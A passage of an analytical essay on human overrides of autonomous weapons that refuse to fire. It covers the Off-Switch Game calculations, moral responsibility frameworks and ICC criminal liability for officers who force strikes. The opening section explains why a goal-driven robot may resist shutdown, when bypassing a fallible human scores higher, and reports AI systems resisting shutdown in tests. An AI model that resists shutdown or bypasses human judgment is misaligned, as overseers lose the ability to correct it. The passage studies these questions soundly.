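So far, we have assumed that the robot accepts any override that reaches it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that works out the best action on its own would let people intervene. A robot with a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

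In the game, the robot is considering an action. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that switching off is worth 0. These numbers are invented. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

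| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the action to a perfect judge | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Waiting for the human is worth twice as much as acting, because the human blocks the one case in five that would have gone badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly.

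Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The expected value of deferring becomes:

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

With an error rate *e* of 10%, deferring to the human is worth 6.8, still well above the 4 from bypassing her. The two options are equal when *e* is one third, and above that rate the robot does better by bypassing her. Most of the loss comes from good actions that she stops. Someone who never allowed a bad action but stopped half of the good ones would cancel the whole benefit of waiting.

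The robot has a reason to ask the human only if it is uncertain about the action's value. If it were sure that the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking and would lose value whenever the human stopped it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear that the car should drive safely, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

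Later work supports the main result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, whereas the original assumed particular mathematical forms for both. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers cannot simply make robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence is not much use.

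Researchers have since reported that some AI systems resist being shut down in tests, so the problem is no longer purely theoretical.

### From stopping a robot to forcing it

The human in the game has only a negative override. She can stop an action or permit one that the robot has proposed, but she cannot make the robot act if it switches itself off. Work on the wider "shutdown problem" has a similar focus. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the aim as a machine that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor triggers its own shutdown, and that otherwise works effectively. A machine could meet all of these conditions and still refuse every order to fire.

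The same arithmetic can be extended to a positive override by reversing the odds. Suppose the robot refuses because the action is worth −20 with probability 0.8 and +10 with probability 0.2. Refusing is worth 0. If one person can force the action and errs with probability *e*, the override is worth:

0.2 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.8 × *e* × 20 = 2 − 18*e*

Letting a person force an action is better than a final refusal only if the person is wrong less than one time in nine. In the stopping example, people could be wrong up to a third of the time before the robot did better without them. These figures depend on the invented values, but people will need much better judgment to force an action than to stop one whenever the robot is usually right to refuse and a wrongful act is worse than a missed opportunity.

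Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of a second human to future work. In this example, if two people must agree and they judge independently, each can be wrong up to about 26% of the time before the override does more harm than good. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 16%. This supports Arkin's choice to require two people to force a shot and only one to stop it, as long as the second person does not simply repeat the first one's mistake.

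The sums also hold only if doing nothing is harmless. If the drone is protecting a patrol, a wrongful refusal might count as −10 because soldiers die. A final refusal would then be worth −2 on average, and a single key-holder could err up to 20% of the time before the override became worse than no override.

A more serious problem is that the game, like Milli and colleagues' model of obedience, measures value by what the human wants, so an order to kill mourners does not count as an error if the commander means it. The error rate for a positive override therefore has to include crimes as well as mistakes, and an officer who never misreads a map could still be wrong far more than one time in nine.

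## Who is morally responsible when an override is used?

An officer who forces a strike on mourners because he wants them dead is clearly to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when two officers, acting in good faith, override a refusal that turns out to have been right. Suppose they think the drone's map is out of date, turn their keys and kill twenty people at a funeral. The officers played a part, but so did the engineers who wrote the drone's software and the commander who sent it. Arkin and colleagues write that the officers must accept all responsibility for their actions.

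### The responsibility gap

That claim answers an argument about machines that learn. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the operator of a learning machine can no longer predict its behaviour, even in principle. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control, so it would be unjust to blame the operator. If nobody else had enough control either, there is a responsibility gap.

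In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons when he objected to blaming the commanding officer. The ethics of war requires someone to be responsible for a possible war crime, and he thinks blaming the officer would be unjust to the victims too. He concluded that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical.

Arkin and colleagues agree that someone must be responsible, but they think an army can decide in advance who that is, partly by having developers accept responsibility for each rule they write. Matthias accepted that people can check and correct a machine whose facts and rules are in symbolic form. The governor's explicit rules are therefore a fair reply to him, but that reply doesn't cover any learned software that identifies targets. Arkin and colleagues also admit that it would be naive to expect their responsibility advisor to solve every problem of this kind.

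Sparrow later conceded in *Robots and Respect* that his argument was controversial and probably depended on a more demanding idea of autonomy. Some weapons in development seemed to him to have no agency, so it made sense to see them as tools that transmit a commander's intentions. But he added that the more people praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe it is only a tool.

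An override largely avoids Sparrow's original objection, because two people have chosen this particular strike and can be blamed if they chose badly. In that respect, Arkin and colleagues are right to call the robot an extension of its operators.

According to Arkin and colleagues, responsibility for an autonomous robot's actions returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it, even before an override. The officers join those people when they turn their keys, but they do not take over responsibility from the robot. Whether the override makes anyone else less responsible is a separate question.

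### Knowledge, control and pressure

*Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a US Army Research Laboratory technical note by St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), proposes two conditions for holding someone accountable for what a robot does. The person must have been able to predict the moral implications of the robot's behaviour, where such foresight was plausible, and to consider alternatives that might have avoided a bad result. Most people would add that the person must not have been pressured so heavily that they could not reasonably have refused.

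A two-key override seems to meet these conditions well. The warning shows the operator which rule the shot would break, and either officer can prevent the shot by doing nothing. If the warning is clear and correct and the officers have time to check it, they have little excuse for a wrongful strike.

The warning is less useful if the robot has often been wrong. Suppose the drone has objected to twenty strikes because its map showed graves that were no longer there. The officers have some reason to doubt its twenty-first objection. They should still check, but they are less to blame for doubting it than officers whose drone had always been right. Anyone who knew the map was wrong and didn't correct it also deserves some of the blame.

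A warning can also be true but incomplete. Sparrow argues that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgments reliably, we cannot trust it to notice when its judgments might be unreliable. By the same reasoning, we cannot trust it to raise every objection it should. If the drone mistakes mourners for fighters, its warning will mention the graves but not the mourners. An operator who ticks the only box on the screen may believe that he has dealt with every objection. He is to blame for the mourners' deaths only if he should have looked more carefully himself.

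Arkin and colleagues note that at the Nuremberg trials, a soldier could not escape personal responsibility just by showing that he had followed orders. He also had to believe that the act was morally and legally permissible, and that it was the only morally reasonable choice. An operator who has just ticked a box beside the rule that forbids the shot will find it hard to claim that he thought the shot was permissible.

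The operator has seen the warning and therefore cannot plead ignorance, but is under more pressure to agree. The superior is freer to refuse but does not have to read the warning. If the superior insists on the strike after hearing only that "the map is wrong again", the operator can plead pressure and the superior can plead ignorance. Neither excuse is very good, because the superior could have asked to see the warning, and a bad performance review is minor compared with killing twenty people. Still, an army that wants its officers to be fully responsible should not give one of them the knowledge and the other the freedom to refuse.

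Lack of time is a better excuse. St Amant and colleagues describe a convoy of supply trucks, some driverless, travelling from Kuwait into Iraq. Insurgents on the route ambush convoys by making them stop, so the trucks should stop only in an emergency. A young man steps into the road in front of a driverless truck. He may be part of an ambush or just want to cross, and there are only a couple of seconds to decide.

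Now suppose the truck refuses to drive on and an officer has a button that can force it to. The button gives him control over the truck, but he has only two seconds to decide, which is too little time to find out who the man is. If he presses it and kills an innocent person, much of the blame may belong to whoever gave him a button that nobody could use responsibly in that time.

### What stays with other people

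In St Amant and colleagues' version of the story, the truck hits the man, and three groups could be responsible: those who planned and ran the operation, those who built or tested the robot, and those who designed the training and procedures. If the truck failed to detect him in conditions that the planners should have expected, the planners are accountable. The designers are accountable too if they did not tell the commander about the limits of its sensors. If a sudden dust storm hid him and nobody could have predicted it, nobody is accountable for the failure to detect him.

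All three groups can contribute to a wrongful override. A commander may send out a drone with a map he knows is outdated. An engineer may write a warning so vague that officers cannot check it. An instructor may teach crews to tick the boxes as quickly as possible. The officers who turn the keys did none of these things, and their decision to override does not remove the responsibility of those who did.

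Arkin and colleagues likewise expect "great responsibility" to fall on the people who write the rules of engagement and on those who translate them into a form that a machine can use. This is consistent with their claim that the operators must accept "all responsibility for their actions" if that phrase means only that the operators must answer for their own decision to override. They must answer for that decision, but the engineers remain as responsible for their own work as they were before.

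A stronger reading would need some reason why the officers' choice removes other people's responsibility for what they did earlier. One comes from an example by the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, which the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern include in their paper *Responsibility and Blame*. Someone drops a lit cigarette near a forest and starts a small fire. As it is about to go out, someone else deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second person caused the forest fire.

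The officers' decision to override is also deliberate. If they knew there were mourners in the cemetery and fired anyway, an earlier mistake in the map hardly matters. But officers who override in good faith are relying on what other people told them. They are more like someone who pours from a can labelled "water" that a careless colleague has filled with oil, and the colleague is still responsible for the label.

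### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and the people behind it.

One of her main examples involves an override. In March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

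A presidential commission found that the accident would have been a minor incident without "human failures", and newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading instruments, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and cut corners on testing valves. The operators had less control over the plant than the newspapers suggested.

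The operators at Three Mile Island used a negative override when they stopped the pumps. Arkin and colleagues let a single person use a negative override on a robot because stopping a weapon is usually safe. Stopping the pumps was dangerous, so the operators were blamed for harm they had tried to prevent.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and The New York Times blamed a "computer mistake". Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could only learn that the machine had malfunctioned from patients who felt pain.

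Key-holders are in a much worse position than those technicians. A forced strike that kills mourners could be in the news within hours, and the army will already have a log showing that the robot objected and two named officers overruled it. But it may take months to discover that the robot's objections were usually wrong.

Elish's cases show how the press and officials assigned blame, not how much blame the operators deserved. An officer who ignored a clear warning could also claim to be a moral crumple zone. To test that claim, investigators would have to determine what the officer could have found out before he turned the key and what he could have done about it, and they could not establish either from the log alone.

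### What can a signature do?

Arkin et al. and Slavkovik et al. both ask people to explicitly accept responsibility by typing a name, ticking a box or consenting to liability.

Agreeing to be responsible can change what a person is responsible for. A neighbour who promises to watch a child at a swimming pool has a duty that other swimmers do not, and is to blame if she falls asleep. Similarly, an officer who signs for a mission takes on a duty to know its rules, and one who ticks a box takes on a duty to read the text beside it. The blame comes from failing in that duty, so if the officer reads everything carefully and the robot then fires at the wrong place because of a hidden fault, the signature does not make the officer guilty.

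People can also agree to pay for harm they did not cause, as insurers do. If liability means only paying compensation, Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal could work between the user and the manufacturer. But people cannot transfer blame by agreement. An engineer who knew the map was wrong and said nothing has wronged the people in the cemetery, and their families never agreed to let the officer take the blame instead.

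Consent also means less when a person has little choice or gives it many times a day. Elish recounts that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. A driver who did this fifty times on one journey might check only a few of the lane changes they approved. An officer who has to type their name before every mission could easily fall into the same habit of approving without checking.

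### Do two keys halve the responsibility?

It is tempting to think that each of two key-holders bears half the responsibility for a strike. Chockler and Halpern offer a way to test this idea by measuring how close each person's choice came to being decisive:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person's choice alone. If the choice did not help cause the outcome, the score is 0. For example, if a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters scores 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before a given voter could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

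If the override needs both keys and both officers turn them, either officer could have prevented the strike by refusing, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If one key is enough and both officers turn theirs, one officer's refusal would have prevented the strike only if the other had also refused, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same scores for two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Each child scores 1 if it takes both rocks to break the bottle, and 1/2 if one rock is enough and both hit at once.

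| Keys needed | What the key-holders do | Outcome | Score for that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both turn | The strike goes ahead | 1 each |
| Either one | Both turn | The strike goes ahead | 1/2 each |
| Any two of three | All three turn | The strike goes ahead | 1/2 each |
| Both | Neither turns | The order is not carried out | 1/2 each |
| Both | One turns | The order is not carried out | 1 for the one who declines, 0 for the other |

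On this measure, everyone whose key is necessary for a strike scores 1, even if the strike needs ten keys. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, so requiring a second key does not halve anyone's responsibility. The commander who sent the drone also scores 1 if the strike would not have happened without that decision. Spare keys do lower the scores, as the case of three key-holders shows. An army that wants nobody to be able to say "it would have happened anyway" should therefore require every key it hands out.

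A measure based on the Shapley value would give a different answer, and Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working on one. The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the fraction of all the possible orders of acting in which that person makes the difference. If a strike needs two keys, whoever turns the second one completes it. Each officer is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets 1/2. With ten keys, each person would get 1/10.

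The Shapley value seems wrong for dividing blame, though it is a sensible way to split a bill. If two people knowingly push a car over a cliff with someone inside, and neither could have moved it alone, each is fully guilty of killing that person. American law on compensation often works similarly. Chockler and Halpern quote the principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease just because another also caused the injury. That principle would apply even to the two officers who score 1/2 because either key was enough.

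### What the score leaves out

The degree of responsibility takes no account of what the officers knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed:

Degree of blame = the sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

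"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" illustrates the difference between the two concepts with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the operator has already turned his key, and the superior thinks there is a 10% chance that the people in the cemetery are mourners. If she turns hers, her degree of blame for killing mourners is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If she had read the warning and looked at the video, she would have put the chance at 60%, so her degree of blame based on what she should have known is 0.6. Chockler and Halpern accept that either estimate may be relevant. For a key-holder, the second is clearly better, because otherwise officers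 could reduce their blame by not looking at the screen.

Luck also matters less when we judge people by their degree of blame. Suppose that two pairs of officers override the same warning on the same evidence, and the first pair kills fighters while the second kills mourners. Only the second pair has any responsibility for killing mourners, but all four officers took the same risk and are equally to blame. An army that reviewed only the overrides that ended badly would miss the first pair's carelessness. St Amant and colleagues describe a similar puzzle, in which a driver regularly rolls through a stop sign, as nearly all his neighbours do, and one day injures a child. He would rightly blame himself, though his neighbours were just as careless.

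The formula gives an odd result for the operator, who turns the first key. If he also sees a 10% chance of mourners but expects the superior to refuse half the time, his degree of blame is only 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The more careful he expects her to be, the lower his blame. But a key-holder should not pass on a doubtful request and count on someone else to stop it.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that neither score accounts for intentions or alternatives. They say President Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires looking at what else he could have done. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure of responsibility.

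Rank makes no difference either when both keys are necessary. They propose giving some people's contributions more weight than others', using a formula that divides a person's own weight by the sum of that weight and the weight of the other changes needed. No other changes are needed here, so a general and a private would both still score 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, but the measure is still only a starting point for deciding what two officers deserve.

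### When nobody turns a key

People can also be responsible for letting a false refusal stand. Suppose fighters are attacking a patrol from a field that used to be a cemetery. The drone refuses to fire, nobody overrides it, and three soldiers die.

If neither officer turned a key, each has a responsibility score of 1/2 for the order not being carried out, because neither key would have worked without the other. If the operator turned his key and the superior declined to turn hers, the superior scores 1 and the operator scores 0. The scores do not show why a person did nothing. If the operator never told the superior about the robot's refusal, she still scores 1/2, though she could not have overridden a refusal she had not heard about. Her degree of blame could be 0, unless she should have been checking.

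Responsibility also depends on what we expect of the officers. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causation that takes account of what is normal, because this affects what people count as a cause. If standing orders require officers to check every refusal while troops are under fire, failing to check departs from the norm, so it is natural to blame that failure. If officers have learned to use the override only in a catastrophe, it seems fairer to blame whoever made that policy.

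An officer who declines for good reasons may still be wrong. Suppose the operator has turned his key, and the superior thinks there is a 70% chance that the people on the screen are mourners and a 30% chance that they are fighters about to kill the patrol. Her degree of blame is 0.7 for killing mourners if she turns her key, and 0.3 for the soldiers' deaths if she declines. She can still act rightly, even though she cannot get both scores down to zero. If she has no time to learn more, declining is the right choice, and she should not be blamed if the people turn out to be fighters.

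The formula also ignores the moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. Most of us would judge an officer who wrongly forces a strike on mourners more harshly than one who wrongly respects a refusal, even if the same number of people die. But this difference doesn't excuse an officer who knows there are no civilians in the field, has a working key and plenty of time, and lets the patrol die to avoid the paperwork.

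Without a positive override, the officers could not be blamed for failing to use one, but the designers would have to answer for leaving it out. Leaving it out may still be right, for the reasons that favour making some refusals final, but the designers should not blame the soldiers' deaths on the drone alone. Adding an override makes the officers responsible for whether they use it each time the robot refuses, even when they do nothing.

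### Does the robot bear a share?

The drone's refusal is one of the causes of the patrol's deaths. If the drone had agreed to fire, the officers would not have needed to act, so the refusal scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. But they also use the measure to score individual states of a system when analysing computer programs. Nobody would blame those states, so the score does not show that the drone deserves blame.

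St Amant and colleagues argue that robots are not moral agents, now or in the foreseeable future, mainly because robots do not care about anything. A robot might choose between actions, classify them as right or wrong and even justify its choice. That is much of what we expect of a responsible person, but we also expect people to care about what they have done. Punishing or rewarding a robot may change its behaviour, but the robot does not care about being held to account.

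They also ask which robot we would be blaming. The drone that refused might be one of many exact copies, might have received new software since the incident, or might make its decisions on a remote server it shares with other machines. Updating every copy to prevent another false refusal is a sensible way to repair equipment, but it would be a strange way to treat moral agents, because it changes robots that did nothing wrong on the basis of what they might have done.

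St Amant and colleagues cite philosophers who disagree. Peter Asaro and John Sullins think robots can already be moral agents to a limited extent, and Daniel Dennett thought future robots might be. The objection about copies is weaker than the one about caring, since a person with an identical twin is still responsible for what they do. If someone built a robot that really cared about the people in the cemetery, the argument would have to change.

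Even then, the robot's share of the blame would not have to reduce anyone else's. Two officers who knowingly kill mourners are no less guilty because a third person helped them, and the same would be true if a robot helped them. A robot that had objected to the strike would deserve even less blame, because it had tried to stop them.

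## Who is criminally responsible for an override in war?

Two officers can deserve serious blame for a strike without being guilty of a war crime. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes when national authorities are unwilling or unable to. It generally convicts people only of harm that they intended or knew they would cause, so carelessness is usually not enough. If an override kills mourners, each officer's guilt therefore depends largely on what that officer knew when turning the key.

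### Soldiers and unlawful orders

Armies punish soldiers who disobey lawful orders, but under US military guidance quoted by Arkin and colleagues, soldiers are "bound to obey only lawful orders". A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can sometimes defend himself by saying he was following orders. Under the American rule, this defence fails if he knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

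Lawyers call an order manifestly unlawful if its illegality is obvious. In 1918, a German submarine sank the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, and then fired on the survivors' lifeboats. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921, although their commander had given the order, because everyone knew that killing shipwrecked people was illegal. The order to kill the wounded man in the Apache video is similar. The legality of an order to bomb a bridge that a few civilians may be crossing is less obvious, because it depends partly on how much the bridge matters to the enemy, which the pilot may not know.

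Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows the defence of superior orders only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey the order, the soldier did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

These rules favour obedience in doubtful cases, partly because a soldier who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can face a court-martial. A robot does not need that protection, so its designers can have it refuse every order that breaks one of its rules, including orders whose legality is debatable. A robot's refusal is therefore poor evidence that an order was manifestly unlawful.

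### A subordinate that nobody can punish

Arkin and colleagues ask whether a robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They suggest that the superior-orders defence is relevant to a robot that cannot understand the ethical consequences of an order. This is a strange use of the defence, since only someone who could face a charge needs one. Marchant, Allenby and colleagues report in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* that Peter Asaro doubts anyone could meaningfully punish a robot, because ideas such as deterrence and rehabilitation do not seem to apply to it.

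Losing that deterrent matters because a general who wants a massacre normally has to find soldiers willing to risk prison, and some will refuse. With an obedient robot, he doesn't need them. A robot that refuses unlawful orders would make the massacre harder again, but the threat of prison doesn't make the robot more likely to refuse. Requiring a second key restores a little of the deterrent, because the general then needs an accomplice who could also go to prison.

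A two-key override works best if nobody can order a key-holder to turn a key. Otherwise, the superior could order the operator to agree, and an operator who declined would risk a charge of disobedience. Regulations that left each key-holder free to decline would also prevent an officer who turned a key in a criminal strike from relying on Article 33, because he would have had no legal obligation to obey.

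Giving one key to an outsider complicates matters legally. Arkin and colleagues want the system to verify that only military personnel are in charge of it, because civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations. A military image analyst from another unit could hold the key, but a civilian contractor with the same skills should only advise.

### What the officers must have known

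Suppose a captain operates the drone, a major is his immediate superior, and a colonel commands them both. An engineer wrote the drone's constraints. The drone refuses to fire into the cemetery, the captain and the major turn their keys, and the missile kills twenty mourners.

The ICC can normally hear such a case only if the strike took place in a member state or the accused are nationals of one. The United States has never joined. Afghanistan joined in 2003, so the court could in principle try American officers for a strike there, though the US government rejects its jurisdiction over them.

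The obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to attack hospitals, historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, provided they are not military objectives. That list does not clearly include ordinary cemeteries, so an officer can break one of the drone's rules without committing a crime under the Statute.

A third crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This could apply if the officers aimed at fighters but knew that the blast would kill the mourners beside them. The Statute includes this crime only for wars between states, so the charge would probably not cover a strike on insurgents.

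Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". In the appeal of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader and the first person the court convicted, the judges interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty.

The major has the necessary intent if she knows that the people on the screen are mourners, but not if she honestly believes they are fighters, even when a more careful officer would have realized they were not. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility when it removes the mental element of the crime.

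Earlier courts also took honest mistakes into account. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated much of northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they did not. An American tribunal at Nuremberg thought he might have been wrong about the need for the destruction, but acquitted him on that charge because it judged him on the situation as he had honestly seen it.

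The case is harder if the major thinks there is a 60% chance that the people are mourners and fires anyway. This is recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The ICC probably would not accept recklessness, given how its judges have read Article 30. A prosecutor could argue that the crime has its own mental element, because its definition uses the word "intentionally" and Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided". But it would be odd to read "intentionally" as a weaker requirement than intent.

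The legal scholar Marta Bo examined this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021). It matters for autonomous weapons because their users will often be risking civilians' lives rather than trying to kill them. Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin returned to risk-taking in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that also stresses the need to trace what a weapon does back to particular people.

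An override makes the problem smaller. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. In an override, the captain and the major see one target on the screen and can read the robot's objection. But if they doubt the objection, they may be aware only of a risk, and the ICC would probably require more than that.

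National law can cover some of what the Rome Statute leaves out. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, so a court-martial could convict an officer who forced a strike without checking the map.

### Committing, ordering and helping

If both officers know that the people are mourners and agree to kill them, they commit the crime jointly under Article 25. In the Lubanga case, the judges required a common plan and an essential contribution from the accused, meaning that he could have prevented the crime by not doing his part. A two-key override requires both keys, so each officer's contribution is essential and neither could plausibly claim to have been only a helper.

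Now suppose that only the major knows, from a newer video, that there are civilians at the funeral. She tells the captain that everyone there is a fighter, and he believes her, so he lacks intent. The major can still be guilty of committing the crime "through another person", which Article 25 allows whether or not the other person is criminally responsible. The drone could not be that other person because in law it is a weapon. Someone who makes it fire at civilians therefore commits the crime directly, as if with a rifle.

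If the captain hesitates and the major tells him to turn his key, she may also be guilty of ordering the crime. The Article 33 defence will rarely help the captain, because an order to kill people he knows to be mourners is manifestly unlawful, and if he thinks they are fighters, he lacks intent and does not need the defence.

The defence could matter if the captain understood the facts but misunderstood the law. In a war between states, for example, he might know that some mourners will die but trust the major's view that an enemy general at the graveside is important enough to justify their deaths. If he had read the responsibility advisor's restatement of the law, he would find it harder to argue that he did not know the order was unlawful.

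People who never turn a key can be guilty of aiding the crime, but Article 25 requires them to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An analyst who forges a map so that the officers will feel safe killing mourners might meet that test, but a technician who repairs the radio link during a routine shift would not. If the map fooled the officers and they are innocent, a prosecutor could argue that the analyst committed the crime through them.

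The engineer would rarely be guilty either. Arkin and colleagues note that badly written or badly explained rules of engagement have contributed to unlawful acts by human soldiers. A mistake in the drone's rules could likewise kill many people, but an honest mistake is not a crime under the Statute. Building an override that someone might abuse is not enough for guilt, because the engineer does not build it to help commit a crime. Engineers can therefore be morally responsible for much that the ICC could not convict them of.

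### When the colonel becomes a perpetrator

The colonel can be guilty even if he gave no order. Under Article 28, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit them. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them for investigation. Finally, the crimes must have resulted from his failure to control his forces properly. Because the test includes "should have known", this is the only part of the case in which carelessness could lead to a conviction at the ICC.

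Article 28 depends on someone else having committed a crime. If the drone mistakes mourners for fighters and attacks without an override, it has no criminal intent, and there may be no crime that the colonel failed to prevent. If two officers force the attack, they are human subordinates who could be guilty. But if both made an honest mistake, they have committed no crime under the Statute, and the colonel cannot be liable for failing to stop one.

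The table shows how the colonel's criminal responsibility depends on his part in the override, assuming that the captain and the major know they are killing mourners.

| What the colonel does | Likely basis for a charge at the ICC |
|---|---|
| He has no reason to expect the strike and reports it for investigation when he learns of it. | None |
| He learns of the override in time to stop the attack, realises that the targets are mourners, and does nothing. | Command responsibility (Article 28) |
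| He knows that the targets are mourners and tells the officers to override the refusal. | Ordering the crime (Article 25) |
| He knows that the targets are mourners and enters one of the two codes himself. | Committing the crime jointly (Article 25) |

A drone's refusal protects a commander in a way, because the drone does not fire if he lets the refusal stand. If he orders an override, he takes part in the attack. A two-key system makes his role easy to prove if it records who asked for the override as well as who entered the codes.

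A colonel who reads the advisor's message about an override while the drone is still moving into position can stop the attack, and would have trouble explaining why he didn't. If the missile has already landed, he can still preserve the evidence and refer the officers for investigation. A commander who receives fifty such messages a week may miss the important one. Whether he should have known would then depend on what he had learned from earlier messages, for example that the same two officers had already forced several doubtful strikes.

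### What the warning proves

A prosecutor must prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt and usually has to infer it from the circumstances. Marchant and colleagues suggest that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations. The override log would record some of that conduct, but it is better evidence of what the screen displayed than of what the officers believed.

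The wording of the warning therefore matters. "Cultural property within 50 metres" describes a place but doesn't indicate whether the people there are civilians, so it is weak evidence that the captain meant to attack civilians. "Twelve people appear unarmed, and four appear to be children" would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the captain could point out that the same software had mistaken fighters for children the week before.

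Suppose the log shows that the captain ticked the box less than a second after the warning appeared, so he almost certainly did not read it. At a court-martial for dereliction of duty, this could convict him, but at the ICC it might help him, because someone who did not read a warning learned nothing from it. Judges might infer that he already knew what the warning contained, but they would need other evidence.

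A log can also contain evidence that clears people. It might show that the major asked for a newer image and that an analyst assured her the graves were gone. Or it might show that she entered her code without opening the warning, which her lawyer would cite in her defense.

### If the robot was wrong

Suppose the map was out of date, the field contained no graves, and everyone the missile killed was a fighter. The attack would then be lawful, and overriding the drone would not make it a crime. Breaking one of the drone's constraints in a lawful attack is at most a breach of military regulations. But the log would record that two officers overruled an objection about cultural property, and investigators who read the log without checking the site might wrongly suspect a crime.

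If the captain had declined to turn his key, he would not have committed a war crime either, even if the fighters had gone on to kill a patrol. But if the major had ordered him to turn it, he might have disobeyed a lawful order by declining. That is another reason for regulations to leave key-holders free to decline, since an officer who fears a court-martial for trusting the robot's warning is likely to ignore the warning.

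The officers might instead believe that the people are mourners and override the drone in order to kill them, when the people are actually fighters. No civilian would die, but under Article 25, people can be guilty of attempting a crime if they take a substantial step towards it and fail because of circumstances independent of their intentions. It is debatable whether this covers a crime that could not have succeeded because there were no civilians to attack. Probably nobody would investigate, because the strike would look like a success.

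### The responsibility of the state

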